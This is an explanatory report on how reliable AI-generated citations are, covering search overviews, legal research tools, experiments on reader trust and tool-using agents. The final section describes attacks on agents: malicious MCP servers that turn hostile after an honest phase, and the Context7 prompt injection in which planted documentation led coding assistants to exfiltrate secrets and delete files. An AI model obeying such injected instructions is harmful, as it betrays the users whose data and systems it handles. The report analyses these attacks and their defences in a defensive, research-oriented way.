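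### Overviews on medical questions

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker support. In September 2026 the researchers entered 3,611 health questions into Google, and an overview appeared for 96.4 percent of them. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published with physician-written marking criteria.

The overviews contained 24,060 statements. About a fifth of these were factual statements with no citation. The researchers could check 12,175 statements against the pages cited for them, and those pages supported only 47.1 percent of them.

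The program that did the scoring, HallOumi, was stricter than people. Human coders checked 100 statements. HallOumi passed 76.1 percent of the statements that the coders considered supported (its sensitivity) and rejected 90.9 percent of those they considered unsupported (its specificity). A standard formula uses these two figures to estimate the true rate from the observed one:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

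= (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 0.567

The corrected estimate is therefore 56.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 45 to 69 percent. The interval is wide because the estimate depends on only 100 hand-checked statements.

The two studies largely agree on source quality, although Agnoli and colleagues think their results conflict with those of Xu and colleagues. They see a conflict because pages cited in the medical overviews scored slightly lower than the top five ordinary results on four of six credibility criteria. Xu and colleagues also found no advantage for cited pages when they compared them with the top five.

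Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 mark the overviews against the physicians' criteria. For 2,065 overviews, the physicians had named specific inaccurate or harmful statements to avoid, and 22.2 percent of these overviews contained at least one. The accuracy and completeness of an overview were unrelated to how well its citations supported it (correlation of 0.01), and overviews without any citations scored as well as the rest.

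One explanation the researchers offer for this result is that Gemini often answers from memory and adds the links afterwards, which a reader can't detect by opening them. Another is that the cited pages themselves are out of date or depart from the medical consensus, so following them faithfully doesn't make an answer more accurate. Telling these explanations apart would require asking Gemini the same questions without retrieval. On short, single questions, the correlation was slightly positive but still very weak, at 0.06.

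### How one product gets two such different rates

One study reports that 11.0 percent of what AI Overviews state is unsupported and the other reports 52.9 percent, but the two percentages measure different things.

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches, half of them about sports | Health questions with a median length of 31 words |
| Unit counted | A single fact | A paragraph or bullet point |
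| Pages that can support it | Any page cited in the overview | Only the pages cited for that paragraph or bullet |
| Automatic judge | Grok 4.1 Fast, a general language model | HallOumi, a program built for checking support |
| Effect of an unreadable page | The claim may count as unsupported | The statement drops out unless a readable page supports it |
| Unsupported | 11.0% | 52.9%, or 43.3% after correction |

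One statement from the medical study shows how much the method matters. A parent asked whether to call a doctor after her child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages contained that advice.

In the medical study, HallOumi splits the paragraph or bullet containing the instruction into sentences and compares each sentence with each passage of the pages cited for that bullet. A sentence passes if HallOumi assigns at least a 50 percent probability of support from any one passage, and a bullet passes if at least half of its factual sentences pass. HallOumi and the human coders both classified this instruction as unsupported. If the instruction had shared a bullet with one supported sentence, the whole bullet would have passed.

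The other method, used by Xu and colleagues, starts by having a model extract facts from the overview. The model is prompted to leave out advice and instructions to the reader, so "Keep the child awake" would not be counted. If the overview had instead stated the idea as a fact, such as "sleep is dangerous after a head injury", the model would extract that claim and compare it with every page cited anywhere in the overview. If no cited page mentioned it, both studies would call it unsupported. If only a page cited for a different bullet mentioned it, Xu and colleagues would count it as supported, but Agnoli and colleagues would not.

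Checking whole sentences instead of single facts can by itself produce a large gap in the share of text reported as unsupported. Suppose 89 percent of facts are supported, each sentence contains three facts, and whether one fact is supported is independent of the others. All three facts are then supported in 0.89³, or about 70 percent, of sentences. Checking whole sentences would therefore give an unsupported rate of about 30 percent, while checking single facts in the same text would give 11 percent.

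The choice of judge explains about ten percentage points, the difference between HallOumi's raw and corrected rates. It can't explain everything, because an earlier analysis reported in The New York Times also used HallOumi and found 67 percent of statements supported. In the other study, human annotators agreed with Grok on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

The medical subject doesn't seem to be the reason either. Health was the best-supported topic in the study of trending searches, with 94.8 percent of claims supported, although only 74 overviews covered it. The HealthBench questions are longer and more complicated, and many are requests for advice. But complexity had only a modest effect within the medical study, where support fell from 52 percent for the simplest questions to 46 percent for the most complex.

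Accounting for unreadable pages doesn't close the gap. These pages make the lower figure too high, as the 5.3 percent estimate shows. The medical study excluded 2,618 statements because of them. If all of those statements were supported, the uncorrected support rate would rise from 47 to 56 percent, and if none were, it would fall to 39 percent.

The 11 percent figure is the better guide to how often a single fact in a popular search lacks backing. A parent who clicks the link beside a piece of medical advice faces a risk closer to the higher figure, because she will check only that page, not the seven or eight others the overview cites.

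### Legal research tools and their documents

Legal research tools draw on much better documents than the open web offers. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, hold court decisions, statutes and regulations, and the public can't add to them. A lawyer who uses an AI tool built on such a database can usually trust that the documents are genuine, but she also has to trust the tool to choose the right ones and describe them correctly.

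The companies presented retrieval as a solution to hallucination, and LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims. They publicly preregistered 202 legal questions, ran them through three products and GPT-4 between March and May 2024, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported something. They counted it as incomplete if it was a refusal, or if it was correct but lacked citations for its key points.

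| System in 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | about 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | more than 1 in 6 |
| GPT-4 without retrieval | – | – | 43% |

(The rate for GPT-4 is from LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).)

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4 itself, so much of the difference between GPT-4's 43 percent and the tool's 33 percent may come from retrieval. But GPT-4 had instructions not to hedge, which may have raised its rate. Some of the products' advantage also came from giving fewer full answers. Full answers from Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

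LexisNexis kept its promise only in the sense that its links led to real documents. When asked for notable opinions written by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI named a real case that a different judge had decided.

These rates are out of date. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that both companies have since released new products, Protégé from Lexis and CoCounsel from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. Both companies disputed the study. Thomson Reuters reported a lower hallucination rate in its own tests, but neither company has published its data.

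### Legal tests since 2024

The best evidence for retrieval comes from a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, which LLRX summarises. In late 2024, 127 law students did legal tasks with or without AI. Those using Vincent AI, a tool with retrieval, produced about as many hallucinations as students without any AI. Those using o1-preview, a reasoning model without retrieval, wrote better analysis but introduced hallucinations. Both tools made the students much more productive. The trial measured the work students handed in, so the results reflect any corrections they made before submitting it.

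For *VLAIR* (2025), Vals AI tested three specialised tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT on 200 US legal research questions. According to LLRX, the specialised tools were accurate 78 to 81 percent of the time, ChatGPT 80 percent, and a control group of lawyers 69 percent. These figures are for accuracy, and an accurate answer can still have a bad citation. ChatGPT was searching the web, so the test compared two kinds of grounding and doesn't show how a model would score without any. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders were absent.

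Better models have not clearly made retrieval unnecessary. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research that found the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1, since superseded, produced more hallucinated citations than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

### Real cases that don't say what the citation claims

A lawyer can catch an invented case by typing its citation into a database and finding nothing. A real case passes that test, so she then has to find the relevant passage and decide whether it states the court's ruling or only one side's argument. She must also check that no higher court has overruled the case and that it applies in her client's jurisdiction.

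The 2024 study documents many errors of this kind. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court had decided. In another answer, it presented a policy announced by the defendant, a games company, as the court's view. Someone who skimmed either opinion would find the right subject and much of the right wording. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives a subtler example, an answer that cites a federal rule for a 30-day deadline to appeal. The rule contains that deadline but allows 60 days in civil cases where the US government is a party. A lawyer who checks the citation but stops reading at "30 days" may still have the wrong deadline.

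Software also has difficulty checking citations. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether 14 model configurations could detect errors introduced into real legal citations. Some altered citations pointed to the wrong case, and others pointed to the wrong page of the right case. The models caught 93 to 100 percent of the wrong cases, but only 37 to 61 percent of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent in lawyers' briefs. They missed wrong pages because those pages dealt with the right topic. A wrong page number is often a minor slip, since the case may support the claim elsewhere, but a checker that relies on topic will also miss serious misstatements.

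Checkers also raise false alarms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted errors into excerpts from legal briefs and had models look for them. GPT-5, which could look things up as it worked, found 84.4 percent of the errors, with an F1 score of 55.0 percent. F1 combines recall R, the share of errors found, with precision P, the share of alarms that are correct:

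F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A recall of 0.844 and an F1 score of 0.55 imply a precision of about 0.41, so roughly six in ten alarms were false. A lawyer would have to read many sound citations to find the bad ones, but that is still less work than reading all of them.

Two features of the 2024 products made checking harder. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote its answer first, then added citations and left out any case that Westlaw had marked as no longer good law. If they are right, this safeguard removed the citation that would have shown users the rule was outdated. In an answer about abortion, Lexis+ AI applied a standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022, and cited a real case that described the old standard. No court had overturned that case, and Lexis displayed a favourable symbol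 beside it, so a lawyer who read the case and looked at the symbol would have found nothing wrong.

Such errors reached a US federal appeals court in *United States v. Farris* (2026), a Sixth Circuit case. A defence lawyer had his staff produce the first draft of a brief with Westlaw's CoCounsel, then worked on it himself for six hours. Every authority the court questioned was real, but three quotations appeared nowhere in the cited sources, and the brief described a decision that upheld a longer sentence as reversing it. The judges became suspicious partly because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They removed the lawyer from the case, denied him payment and referred him for possible discipline.

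An invented quotation is easier to catch than a misstated ruling, because searching the cited document for the quoted words finds nothing. The same court had just sanctioned two other lawyers over briefs with both faults. According to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026), the lawyers repeatedly attributed a sentence about frivolous claims to a case that doesn't contain it and is about calculating lawyers' fees.

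Court records can't show how often this happens. *Commit or Abstain?* mentions a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) gives an earlier count of more than four hundred, largely from consumer chatbots rather than commercial legal platforms. That fits the evidence that retrieval reduces invented cases, but the same pattern would appear if judges and opposing parties mostly caught the easy errors and missed false descriptions of real cases.

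Some of the matters on the tracker are judges' own orders. Legal databases collect court orders, so a research tool could retrieve and cite an order that contains a false statement of law. A lawyer who opened the link would find a genuine order that says what the tool reported.

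## Experiments on how citations change readers' trust

A citation can make a reader less likely to check an answer in other ways, even if she never opens it. A customer who gets her bank's fraud-line number from a chatbot without a link may compare it with the number printed on her card, which is a reliable check. If the chatbot adds a link, she may feel that the number has already been checked and call it without looking at her card, even though nobody has checked it.

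Some people seem to take a link or a statement of confidence as proof that an AI tool has checked its answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight regular users of AI tools. One said of a link that "it makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". Another said of a chatbot's statement that it was confident, "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

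*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes scepticism (realising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A person can doubt an answer and still act on it, or reject it without checking it. Much of the apparent disagreement between experiments on citations comes from differences in which of these they measured.

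### Ratings of trust

In March 2024, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10 (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025). Participants saw zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a small number that revealed a web address when participants hovered over it. Some participants got the top Google results for the text of the answer, which the researchers called valid citations. Others got addresses picked at random from earlier participants' questions.

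Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, but the difference between one and five was not significant. In a regression, valid citations added 0.39 points to trust, and random ones added 0.27 points less. Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 cited answers (9.77 percent), and checking meant hovering over the citation number rather than opening the page. When they checked random citations, average trust was 7.55, no higher than for answers without citations.

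The gap in trust between valid and random citations is odd, because participants who didn't hover over a citation saw the same citation number either way. If noticing bad links caused the whole gap, the roughly one-tenth of answers that people checked would have had to score almost three points lower, but they scored perhaps half a point lower. The gap therefore probably comes more from chance differences between the people in the two groups than from anyone spotting a bad link. The analysis also treats one person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The safest reading is that citations of either kind raised trust by about 0.4 points, mostly among people who never checked them.

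For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment in the same month, with 4,927 participants matched to the US population by age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone read answers from an early version of Google's AI Overviews to the same nine queries, on topics such as gun control and how often adults need vaccines. One group saw the answers with their reference links and another without them. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a seven-point scale, and the researchers averaged the five ratings.

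The links raised trust by 0.091 points. Li and Aral tested whether link quality mattered by replacing one link in some answers, usually with a broken link and sometimes with a working link to an irrelevant page. This changed trust by 0.021 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants spent the most time and clicked most on their first answer, but a bad link there made no significant difference to their trust either.

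Li and Aral describe this as trust in links that are "hallucinated, invalid or broken", which is a slightly stronger claim than their test supports. They replaced only one of the links in an answer, so a reader who opened a good link had no reason to lower her rating. Their result is good evidence that people overlook a single bad link, but it doesn't establish that a list of entirely invented sources would earn the same trust.

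Both effects are also small, about 4 percent of the scale's range in Ding and colleagues' experiment and 1.5 percent in Li and Aral's. Higher trust does no harm when the answer is right. Participants didn't have to decide anything in either experiment, so the results don't show whether citations led anyone to accept a false answer.

### Decisions about right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured people's decisions in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had got them right. For each question, participants saw an answer from an AI system called "Theta", which was wrong half the time, and then gave their own. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three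 clickable sources, both or neither.

| Theta's answer | Agreed with it, no sources | Agreed with it, three sources |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, no explanation | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Wrong, with an explanation | 82.8% | 76.9% |
| Right, no explanation | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Right, with an explanation | 78.2% | 79.9% |

Sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers and slightly more likely to accept right ones. Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. When Theta gave an explanation and sources together, as most chatbots do, people accepted its wrong answers 76.9 percent of the time, hardly less often than when it gave a wrong answer alone.

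Opening a source helped only somewhat. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened at least one source gave the right answer 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had sources but opened none and 19.5 percent for those given no sources. Participants who opened a source still agreed with the wrong answer 63 percent of the time, even though the pages were real and relevant. Participants chose whether to open a source, and those who did may simply have been more careful.

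People who opened none of the sources also did better than people who had no sources, which is harder to explain. Kim and colleagues suggest that sources may encourage slower thinking. Participants did spend longer on questions with sources, particularly when Theta was wrong.

These results depend on the sources being good. Kim and colleagues found that the sources in their experiment were real, relevant and generally accurate, and they warn that broken or worthless links could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy. No participant saw a planted page that confirmed the false answer.

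The largest experiment found the smallest effect from citations. In June 2025 Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American users of AI a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with source icons, one of several statements of confidence, both, or neither. Participants trusted answers with source icons slightly more than answers with a confidence percentage, but not significantly more than answers with nothing added. After the researchers told participants whether the answer was right, the small differences between designs disappeared, and correctness affected trust far more than anything else did.

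That last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because someone about to take a drug isn't told whether the chatbot was right. The ratings that bear on risk are the ones people gave before they were told. In those ratings, people barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, scoring them 3.78 and 3.63 out of 5 for accuracy, even though the incorrect drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

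### Why the results differ

Kim and colleagues' experiment shows that sources can make people more accurate and overconfident at the same time. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised participants' confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, and the share who answered correctly from 21.8 to 31.8 percent. The group shown sources was therefore more confident even though about two thirds of it was still wrong. A study that measured only confidence or only accuracy would have missed one of these effects.

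The experiments also differed in how much readers could use the sources. Warren and colleagues used a static screenshot, so participants couldn't open the citation icons. The experiment could show whether seeing a source reassured readers, but not whether reading it protected them, and it found very little reassurance. Li and Aral's links worked, but their participants only had to rate an answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants had to commit to an answer and could click through to a page that could correct it.

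Most of the evidence that higher stakes also make readers check more is self-reported. In a survey of 1,000 AI users that Warren and colleagues ran in May 2025, 38.9 percent said they double-check when the subject is important. Studies of behaviour offer less support. Ding and colleagues found no significant difference in checking between political, factual and complex questions, and an earlier experiment on medical questions recorded clicks on only about 7 percent of occasions. Blanchard and colleagues note that none of the studies they reviewed compared high-stakes and low-stakes subjects in the same design. Warren and colleagues' screenshot experiment has since done so, and participants trusted the medical answers least, whatever the chatbot displayed beside them. The experiment did not establish whether this distrust would have led anyone to check.

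Even people with a professional duty to check references don't always do so. In a survey of researchers in *GhostCite* (2026), 39 of 94 authors said they copy reference entries without checking them. Of 30 peer reviewers, 77 percent said they don't check references thoroughly, and 80 percent had never suspected a fake one.

### How often people open sources

The best real-world figure on how often people click citations comes from the Pew Research Center's *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), which analysed a month of web browsing by 900 Americans. People clicked on a cited source in only about 1 percent of visits to pages with an AI Overview.

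So few readers open the citations in AI Overviews that they can't be catching many errors this way, whatever share of the claims is unsupported. The 99 percent who didn't click weren't necessarily reckless. Many searches are for things like a match result or an actor's age, and readers who want to check may click on an ordinary search result instead.

People click on references more often in experiments. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) describes a user study of several chatbots. ChatGPT's users checked references most often, but they hovered over only about 22 percent of them and clicked on about 12 percent. Users were still highly satisfied with a chatbot whose references were less accurate. Each study in the table counts something different, so the figures give only a rough order.

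| Study | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Clicking on a source cited in an AI Overview | About 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | Hovering over a citation | 9.8% of cited answers |
| *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* | Clicking on a reference in ChatGPT | About 12% |
| Kim and colleagues | Opening at least one source | 22–28% of answers with sources |

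The average combines people who behave very differently. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. Most users therefore get no protection from checking, though a company that sees a click rate of 25 percent might assume that each user checks a quarter of the answers.

People report checking much more often. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 94.7 percent said they verify chatbots' answers at least some of the time. Their answers may still be accurate, because someone who opens one link in a hundred could truthfully say the same.

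### Designs that make checking easier

People checked the evidence most often in an experiment that put it on the same screen as the answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims, for instance that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Beside each verdict, two documents it was based on were in closed boxes that participants could each open with one click. Participants could accept the verdict or say that the claim needed more research. Sixty-four percent opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

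That is far above the rates for links to outside pages, but the studies differed in more than where the documents were. These participants had agreed to check facts and had up to five minutes for each claim, and there was no comparison group with ordinary links. Opening the documents also didn't always prevent mistakes, as people accepted 35.7 percent of the incorrect verdicts and 73.4 percent of the correct ones. Since everyone had access to the evidence, the experiment doesn't show how many more wrong verdicts people would have accepted without it.

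Quoting the relevant passage beside the claim should reduce the effort further, and it is what several of the eight interviewees asked for. The fact-checking experiment gives a partial test, because two of its three groups saw explanations that quoted or summarised the key parts of the documents:

| What appeared beside the verdict | Opened every document | Accepted incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|
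| A restatement of the verdict and its certainty | 83% | 35.5% |
| Passages that support the verdict | 57% | 39.5% |
| Passages that make the verdict more or less certain | 55% | 32.1% |

So quoted passages made people less likely to open the documents, though a designer might want the opposite. The differences in how often people accepted incorrect verdicts were not significant. The passages may have given readers some of the information they would otherwise have looked for in the documents, saving them some time. That works only if the passages are faithful to the documents. A model that writes the quotation can invent one, as in the brief that led the Sixth Circuit to remove a lawyer from a case. A safer design would have ordinary software copy the passage from the page and show the sentences around it.

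Leaving out the explanation is a cheaper change, with a clear cost. When Theta was wrong, Kim and colleagues' participants answered correctly 31.8 percent of the time with sources alone and 23.1 percent with sources and an explanation. When Theta was right, the figures were 73.4 and 79.9 percent. If w is the share of questions that the AI gets wrong, sources alone produce more correct answers overall when

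31.8w + 73.4(1 − w) > 23.1w + 79.9(1 − w)

which works out to w above about 0.43. Few people would use a chatbot that bad, so removing explanations from every answer would usually do more harm than good. It could still make sense on topics where a model is known to fail often.

Some evidence supports adding more links. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 59 of the 101 people who saw five citations per answer checked at least one during the session, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw a single citation. Some of that difference may be accidental, because a reader's mouse is more likely to brush one of five citation numbers than a single one.

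Warnings have a weaker record. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no effect on whether medical students took its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. Li and Aral found that highlighting doubtful sentences lowered trust by 0.157 points, more than links had raised it. But people also spent about five seconds less on each answer, so their lower trust didn't lead them to examine the answers more closely.

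None of these designs has been tested against an attacker who prepares for it. In the fact-checking experiment, the researchers removed the publishers' names from the documents to avoid bias. Several participants tried to judge a document's reliability from its style, and some found it more convincing if it contained statistics. A fraudster can easily put statistics on a planted page, so an interface that displays the evidence also needs to show where it came from.

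## Agents that check facts through external tools

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in several steps. Few readers open a citation, but an agent can look up a fact itself by calling a software tool. The user then relies on whoever runs the tool and may never see what the tool returned.

### How a tool call works

Suppose a bank gives its chatbot a tool for looking up phone numbers. A question about the fraud line leads to five steps:

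1. The application that runs the chatbot puts a description of the tool into the model's input. It gives the tool's name, what it does and what information it needs, here the name of a department.
2. The model reads the customer's question and, instead of answering, writes a request containing the tool's name and the word "fraud".
3. The application sends the request to the tool, an ordinary program that searches the bank's directory.
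4. The program returns a number, and the application adds it to the model's input as text.
5. The model writes an answer with that number in it, or makes another call.

The model sees only the tool's description and the result. If someone has tampered with the tool's program, a false number arrives in the same form as a correct one, and the model normally treats it as fact.

The usual way to connect tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared message format that Anthropic released in November 2024. In MCP, the host is the application that contains the model, such as a coding assistant. The server is the program that offers the tools, and the client is the part of the host that handles the connection to one server. The application's maker controls the host and the client, but the server often belongs to someone else, who writes the tool descriptions that the model reads and decides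 what the tools return. According to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026), the protocol has belonged since December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a consortium backed by Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies.

Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, developers should distrust a tool's description of its own behaviour unless it comes from a trusted server, and should get the user's consent before any call. The specification also states that the protocol can't enforce this. According to a later post from the project (Model Context Protocol, 2026), it is up to each client how much weight to give such descriptions. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) describes how the project tightened its authorization rules in July 2026. Those rules help establish who may connect to a server, but they don't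 check whether its results are true.

Tools help most with facts that a model can't hold in memory. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) gives live readings, current statuses and private records as examples. Without a tool, a chatbot can only guess a customer's balance, so nearly every correct answer is due to the tool. The gain is smaller for facts that a model might know, but it can still be large. In Fan and colleagues' test, a web search tool halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate.

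Programmers have a similar problem. Software libraries change after a model's training ends, so an assistant working from memory may use functions that no longer exist. Akar's remedy, in *Context7 is Ready for Enterprise*, is to give the assistant current documentation. He co-founded Upstash, which sells this service, and he gives no figure for how many errors it prevents.

### Servers that start out honest

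In 2025, a package called postmark-mcp worked properly through fifteen versions, but the next update began secretly sending the messages it processed to an outside address. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *TrustShiftProbe*, cite this case as a reason to test servers that become malicious only after a period of normal operation.

In one set of experiments, the server returns true results until the agent's N-th call, and altered results from that call on. A scanner that inspects the server before anyone uses it finds only true results.

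The researchers built 360 tasks, ten for each combination of nine attacks and four fields (finance, navigation, web browsing and code repositories). They ran them on GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.5 Flash, all older than the strongest models of late 2026. An attack counted as successful if the agent's final answer adopted the server's false value, and as failed if the agent answered correctly or pointed out the manipulation. Attacks succeeded in 69.5 percent of the sessions where the agent received an altered result, with rates from 60.2 percent for GPT-5 to 74.1 percent for GPT-4.1.

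The table also shows what happened with SHIELD, the researchers' defence, which sits between the agent and the server. It learns what normal results look like during the honest calls and blocks later results that depart from them. (Figures marked "about" are simple averages of the six models' rates.)

| What the server does | Success without SHIELD | Success with SHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| Returns nothing useful | about 99% | about 99% |
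| Fakes a partial permission failure and drops the limits on using the data | 94.3% | 40.0% |
| Removes privacy or safety labels | 90.8% | 43.1% |
| Returns a record for the wrong entity | 90.6% | 74.0% |
| Reverses the meaning, such as "pass" to "fail" | 87.9% | 38.3% |
| Shifts values a little at each call | 77.1% | 40.5% |
| Cuts results short by faking a fault further upstream | about 53% | about 37% |
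| Collects secrets piece by piece through several tools | about 24% | about 12% |
| Tries to get a secret in one step | about 9% | about 7% |

Attacks that corrupted or withheld data mostly succeeded, while attempts to steal secrets mostly failed. This matches SearchGEO's results on the web. Rostamzadeh and colleagues give much the same explanation, that developers train models to resist hidden commands but not false data.

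The asymmetry has exceptions. Piecemeal theft succeeded 54.8 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. The two attacks that removed restrictions on data were also meant to make the agent disclose something, and they were among the most successful. An agent may refuse to fetch a password and still reveal a private record once the label marking it as private is gone. The thefts in the test needed the model's cooperation, unlike postmark-mcp, which already had the messages because it was the tool that handled them.

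The paper is less convincing on why the attacks work. Rostamzadeh and colleagues call the high success rate direct evidence that the honest phase disarms the agent, but they report no comparison with a server that returns false results from the first call. The honest phase clearly defeats scanners that check a server only once. It may also make a model more credulous, but that has yet to be tested.

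### A real record for the wrong company

Suppose an agent asks a finance server for a company's share prices over the past year, and the server returns a different company's real prices. The prices are consistent with one another, every field has the right format, and the result covers the expected number of days. If the result includes the other company's name, the agent can catch the error by comparing the name with its request, but the server can rewrite the name to match the request.

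SHIELD has little evidence for detecting this substitution. Its quick checks look for missing fields, unexpectedly empty results and numbers outside the range of earlier ones. An honest server also returns different numbers for different companies, so a change in the numbers doesn't reveal a substitution. SHIELD can also use a language model to judge whether a result is plausible, but the published results rely on the quick checks. The model would have the same difficulty, since another company's prices are also plausible. Comparing the result with another source's prices for the company that the agent asked about would reveal the substitution.

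SHIELD can't supply missing data either. When it blocks an empty result, the user at least learns that the server has failed, but she still has no answer, and the attack still counts as successful.

The defence also blocks 7.7 percent of honest results. Rostamzadeh and colleagues call this rate low, and for a single call it is. But if false alarms are independent, an agent that makes ten honest calls has about a 55 percent chance (1 − 0.923¹⁰) of at least one false alarm. A developer would have to decide what the agent does after each alarm, and an agent that simply tries again gives an attacker another attempt.

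### The flaw in Context7

Context7, Upstash's documentation service, has more than 8 million downloads. In February 2026 its developers learned of a flaw that attackers could have used against its users. Anyone could register a library, and the library's maintainer could add instructions to help AI assistants use the documentation. Researchers at Noma Labs discovered that Context7 delivered those instructions exactly as submitted.

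Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports how researchers exploited the flaw. They put hostile instructions into a library's entry. When a coding assistant looked up the library, it searched the computer for files containing secrets, sent their contents to a repository the researchers controlled, and deleted local files. A developer would only have had to ask the assistant a routine question about that library to trigger this.

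This attack was a prompt injection, a type of attack that models in SearchGEO almost always resisted. It may have worked here because this part of Context7 was meant to carry instructions, whereas a command hidden in a web page is out of place. A single demonstration shows that the attack can work, but not how often it would.

Noma disclosed the flaw on February 18, and Upstash released a fix five days later. Infosecurity Magazine found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The magazine calls the flaw critical, but the security firm VulnCheck rated it 6.4 out of 10 (medium) in the official record, NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026).

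Upstash describes several safeguards for Context7. Shannon explains in *Quality and Safety in Context7* that the service gives each library a trust score, which affects the library's ranking. For code repositories, the score uses signals such as the account's age, followers and stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes). Noma's researchers warned that attackers can manipulate such signals. Context7 also screens submissions for prompt injections in two stages.

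Upstash acknowledges that injection is "a real risk" because users submit the documentation. Context7's help page nevertheless says that the screening "ensures" that the retrieved text is safe, without giving an error rate. Akar describes a more dependable option, which lets a company accept only sources on its own list. This makes the service less like the open web and more like an edited handbook, but it excludes every library that nobody has approved.

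Without such a service, a developer relies on the model's memory, which may be outdated. Once she adds one, she also relies on the service's operator and on whoever wrote the entry her assistant retrieves. In February 2026, an attacker needed little more than a GitHub account to corrupt an entry, although he still had to get developers to look up his library.

### Wrong results without an attacker

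Tools also fail by accident. *Tools Fail* (2024), an early experiment on this, gave language models a broken calculator. For (2 + 3) × 5, it might return 21, 205 or −25 instead of 25. A person would reject −25 at a glance, and the experiment tested whether models could do the same on 300 arithmetic problems. They often accepted the wrong result, according to a summary in Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026).

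Kraishan's own experiment introduced faults partway through longer tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. He ran six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families on 24 tasks in 1,920 trials, and made one tool call go wrong in most trials. The faulty calls returned either an error message or a believable but false result, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent or a list with an item missing.

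Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials with an error message, but in only 58.8 percent of those with a false result. The second figure overstates how often false results prompted a report, because agents also reported problems in 26.8 percent of trials where the call had worked. If they would have reported problems at that rate anyway, the false result prompted a report in about 44 percent of the remaining trials, since (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) ≈ 0.44. Kraishan judged the agents by what they wrote, so an agent that recognised a problem without mentioning it counts as having missed it.

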